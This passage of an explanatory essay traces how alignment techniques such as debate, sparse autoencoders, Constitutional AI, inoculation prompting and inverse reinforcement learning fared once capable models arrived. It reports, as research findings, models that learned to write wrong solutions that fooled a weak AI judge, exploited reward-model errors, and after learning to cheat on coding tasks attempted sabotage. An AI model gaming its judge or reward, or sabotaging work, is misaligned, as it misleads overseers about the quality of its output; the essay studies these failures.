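| Judge reads the solution only | 72.6% |
| Judge reads the solution and a critique | 74.7% |
| Computer checks the answer | 77.3% |

Debate closed about 45% of the gap between the weak judge and a perfect checker. Later in training, the model without a critic learned to write wrong solutions that the judge accepted, so its reward kept rising while its accuracy fell. Adding a critic kept accuracy near its peak. This matters more than the narrower gap because, on tasks without an answer key, developers can't see when accuracy peaks and stop training there.

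But the critic's comments could be no longer than 150 words. In early runs without a limit, it wrote longer and longer critiques and won almost every time, because the judge favored length. Kenton and colleagues think debate training probably does this by default. Another 2026 team they cite also saw the critic win with spurious objections, on an easier set of problems. So lying isn't always harder than refuting a lie, at least when the judge is a weak model.

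People may be better judges of debates than weaker AI models. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) describes five experiments in which 507 people judged debates about scientific and technological discoveries. Debate improved their judgments, while its effect on weaker AI judges ranged from a significant improvement to a loss of accuracy.

Researchers have also had to repair the theory of debate, because a dishonest debater can build a long argument with a flaw that even an equally capable honest opponent cannot find. Prover-estimator debate, a set of rules from 2025, made progress on this for problems whose answers do not depend on extremely precise judgments. *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (2026) gives simpler rules for the same problems with a stronger guarantee.

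Researchers proposed debate as an alignment technique about five years before models could argue well in prose. That gave researchers time to find weaknesses in the theory, but the judge's bias toward long critiques appeared only in training runs with capable models.

### Sparse dictionary learning

Alignment researchers did not invent every technique they use. In 1996 the neuroscientists Bruno Olshausen and David Field wanted to know why certain cells in the brain respond to edges. They had a computer describe small patches of photographs as sums of patterns from a learned dictionary, using as few patterns as possible for each patch. A common version of the method minimizes

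|x − Σaᵢdᵢ|² + λΣ|aᵢ|

where x is the patch, each dᵢ is a pattern and aᵢ is the amount of it. The first term punishes inaccurate descriptions and the second punishes using many patterns. A larger λ makes descriptions simpler but less accurate. The dictionary filled up with short edges, much like the ones those brain cells detect.

Almost three decades later, researchers studying the insides of neural networks took up the method for a different problem. Single neurons seemed to respond to unrelated things. One well-known neuron in an image network fired for both cat faces and the fronts of cars. The leading explanation was superposition, in which a network has more concepts than neurons and stores each concept as a combination of neurons. If that is right, dictionary learning could recover the concepts when applied to the neurons' activity instead of a photograph.

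The usual tool is a sparse autoencoder, which Goodfire, an interpretability company, describes as essentially a two-layer network. The first layer turns the activity into a much longer list of numbers, most of them zero, and the second reconstructs the original from it. In 2023 Anthropic used one to split a layer of 512 neurons into more than 4,000 features, including ones for DNA sequences, legal language and Hebrew. A person who rated both without knowing which was which found the features much easier to interpret than the neurons.

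The 27-year delay had little to do with the price of chips. An autoencoder of that size has about 4 million weights, and training it on ten billion examples would take about 2.4 × 10¹⁷ FLOP, which would have cost roughly $30 in 2012 at the price of the Titan supercomputer. Until about 2019, though, nobody had much reason to inspect any existing language model for safety. The remaining delay of about four years seems to have happened because the idea came late.

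The tool also needs more careful checks than it did in neuroscience. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues, 2025) warns that sparse autoencoders and several other methods can produce plausible explanations even for networks with random weights, which have learned nothing. A readable feature is therefore weak evidence unless researchers also test what it does.

### Were the neurons readable all along?

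In October 2026 Nick Cammarata of Goodfire argued that the problem dictionary learning was meant to solve is much smaller than researchers had thought. Cammarata's *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* estimates that about 90% of "neuron poles" (a neuron's positive or negative activity, taken separately) in the language model Qwen3-32B have one main job, about 7% have two related jobs, and 2–4% remain unexplained. In 2023 an OpenAI project that Cammarata started had counted only about 1.7% of neurons in an older model as interpretable, even by its most generous measure.

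Cammarata blames the earlier pessimism on weak tools and an unlucky choice of model. Much of the evidence came from InceptionV1, an old image network whose last layer was almost unreadable. When he retrained it with newer design features but the same size and data, 99–100% of the neurons in that layer became easy to interpret. Many jobs that seemed unrelated also turned out to be connected. One neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and then "do it yourself". He calls his essay a working hypothesis, and the 90% figure depends on what counts as one job and how much weak activity to include.

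Other work supports part of the claim. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) had already found in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* that neurons describe a model's computations about as sparsely as autoencoder features do. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) examined both what makes a neuron fire and what it adds to the model's output. One neuron in Llama 3.1 fires on inputs that look unrelated, the author of the fourth Gospel and the password-cracking tool John the Ripper, but adds the name "John" for both. In their samples, a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% of cases or fewer.

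The hardest question is whether anyone could read a whole network this way. Cammarata's colleagues Tigges, Kowal and others switched off the weakest 92.2% of neuron activations in the experts of a mixture-of-experts model, and its prediction error rose by only 2.9% (*Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, 2026). *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) repeated the test on 23 open models with the same allowance for error. In the Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons needed fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest, but the number needed for each token rose from about 14,000 to about 286,000. Even if each neuron had a clear meaning, a person could not follow that many.

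Dictionary learning may also remain useful elsewhere in the network. In *I don't expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons* (2026), Linsefors expects superposition in the residual stream, the list of numbers that every layer reads and adds to, but not in the neurons. Early results for practical safety work are modest. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (2026), Shone and Dunlap found that neurons chosen by an AI agent or a simple automatic search generally detected harmful text better than a keyword search, but usually less well than classifiers trained on labeled examples.

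If Cammarata is right, early work on InceptionV1 misled people about later networks, and some of the effort spent on autoencoders went into getting around a problem that better network designs had largely removed.

### Techniques that needed capable models

Constitutional AI, which Yuntao Bai and others at Anthropic introduced in December 2022, replaces most human feedback about harmful answers with a short list of written principles. In the first stage, a model answers harmful requests, criticizes each answer using one of the principles, rewrites it, and then trains on the rewritten answers. In the second, a model compares pairs of answers and picks the one in each pair that fits a principle better. These choices train a reward model, as human choices do in preference learning.

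Constitutional AI depends on the model's own judgment. Bai's team tested models of up to 52 billion parameters and found that larger ones were better at picking the more helpful, honest and harmless of two answers. Reasoning step by step helped them further. Having a model critique its answer before rewriting it made the rewrite less harmful in small models, but in the largest ones, asking directly for a rewrite worked about as well. The largest model's critiques were often inaccurate or exaggerated.

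Nobody could have run this test in 2017, when no model could follow a written principle. The test also started from a model already trained on human preferences to be helpful. Constitutional AI therefore came out of experiments with capable models, but it relied on a technique researchers had developed five years earlier. Constitutional AI also has the same weakness. Kenton's runs without a critic, which used this kind of AI feedback, show how a model can learn to fool an AI judge. In that case, a 2018 proposal helped fix this problem with the 2022 method.

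It is harder to imagine anyone inventing inoculation prompting (2025) in advance. Researchers at Anthropic found that when a language model learned to cheat on programming tasks during reinforcement learning, it also began to misbehave elsewhere, for example by attempting sabotage. When they told the model during training that cheating was acceptable in this setting, it still cheated, but most of the wider misbehavior disappeared. A likely reason is that the model no longer learned to associate cheating with being a bad actor. An agent trained only to play Atari games cannot read such an instruction, and it doesn't associate cheating with other kinds of misbehavior.

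### Inverse reinforcement learning

Some alignment work done in advance has found little use so far. Whereas ordinary reinforcement learning finds behavior that earns a given reward, inverse reinforcement learning, which Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell set out in 2000, looks for the reward that would explain a person's behavior. The inverse method seemed a natural way for a machine to learn human values.

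The main difficulty in inferring rewards from behavior was clear from the beginning. Many rewards explain the same behavior, including a reward of zero for everything, which makes all behavior equally good. People also make mistakes. Someone who walks the long way home may enjoy the walk or may not know the shortcut, and the route alone does not show which.

In 2016 Russell and three colleagues proposed a version called cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, the basis of what Russell later called assistance games. In it, a person and a robot both try to maximize the person's reward, but only the person knows what it is. The robot therefore has a reason to watch, ask questions and accept correction.

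Companies mostly used methods other than inverse reinforcement learning. Christiano and colleagues noted in 2017 that it does not directly apply to behavior that people cannot demonstrate, such as controlling a robot whose body is very unlike a human's. InstructGPT was trained to imitate demonstrations, but its reward came from comparisons of model outputs.

Preference learning follows earlier work on rankings much more closely than it follows the 2016 framework. Defenders of the program can reply that its central idea survived, since Christiano and colleagues wrote that preference learning could be seen as a special case of the framework in which the person can only state preferences. That description is fair, but it does not show that the framework led anyone to the method.

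A stronger reply is that the full version took too much computation to try until recently. In 2025 Cassidy Laidlaw, Russell and others trained an assistant for a building game based on Minecraft. The assistant had to work out which of more than 10⁴⁰⁰ possible goals a person had, and it reduced the number of actions people needed to finish their buildings. If the approach works for language models, inverse reinforcement learning will turn out to have been a shelved algorithm.

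### How much of the early work carried over?

Preference learning and debate are the two clearest cases of techniques developed before the models that needed them. The general scheme of each transferred to language models, but researchers had to relearn how to collect feedback, how far a model could safely drift from its starting point, and how to keep a judge from favoring copied sentences or long critiques.

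Early experiments were a better guide to the kind of problem that would arise later than to its details. *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari* (Ibarz, Leike and colleagues, 2018) already reported cases in which a system exploited errors in its reward model. The copied summaries of 2019 and the wrong proofs that fooled Kenton's judge are versions of the same problem, and someone who had read the Atari results would have known to look for it.

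The people may have mattered as much as the papers. Paul Christiano and Jan Leike co-wrote both the 2017 preference paper and the InstructGPT paper, and Christiano also worked on the GPT-2 experiments. By 2022 both had worked at a company with one of the largest language models. A researcher without such access might have waited longer to test an equally good technique, or never tested it properly.

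These examples probably make preparation look more successful than it was, because people mostly remember the methods that worked, as in the history of deep learning. Ouyang and colleagues describe earlier alignment research as mostly theory, small artificial problems and standard language datasets. Few of those projects have a history known well enough to tabulate.

Judgments of failure can also be premature. Debate looked weak in 2022, when the tests used short debates between people, and most neurons looked unreadable in 2023. Inverse reinforcement learning has still had very few tests on large models, so its poor record shows that developers found something easier, but is weaker evidence about whether it would work.
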